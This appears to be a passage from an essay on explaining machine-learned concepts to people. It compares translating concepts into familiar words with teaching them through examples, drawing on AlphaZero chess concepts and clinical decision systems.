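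Familiar words can also make the loss harder to notice. The robot's program could rule out "light on" as the explanation by checking it against successes and failures. A reader who sees the word "sentiment" has no such check and will probably assume the usual meaning.

Teaching someone the original concept preserves more of it, but takes a lot of effort and excludes most people. After studying AlphaZero's continuations, four of the best chess players in the world still missed more than half of the new puzzles. We can't expect patients to go through training before they can understand why a program recommended a drug.

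The person also becomes less able to judge the machine when the concept comes from it. A clinician can tell a system that its "anxiety" is wrong because she knows what anxiety is. With a concept taken from AlphaZero, the program's own moves are treated as the correct answers. Chess players can still test whether the concept helps them win games. In medicine, it may take years to find out whether a new concept helps patients, and until then a doctor could mistake a program's error for an insight.

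Translation is therefore better for explaining a decision to the person it affects, provided that the explanation states what it leaves out. Teaching makes more sense for experts who will use a concept often and can test it independently. Researchers do not yet know how much a translation loses in practice. They could measure this by giving one group of players a written description of a concept and another group AlphaZero's examples, then comparing how well the groups solve new puzzles. Schut and colleagues taught only by example because generated descriptions might have been faulty.
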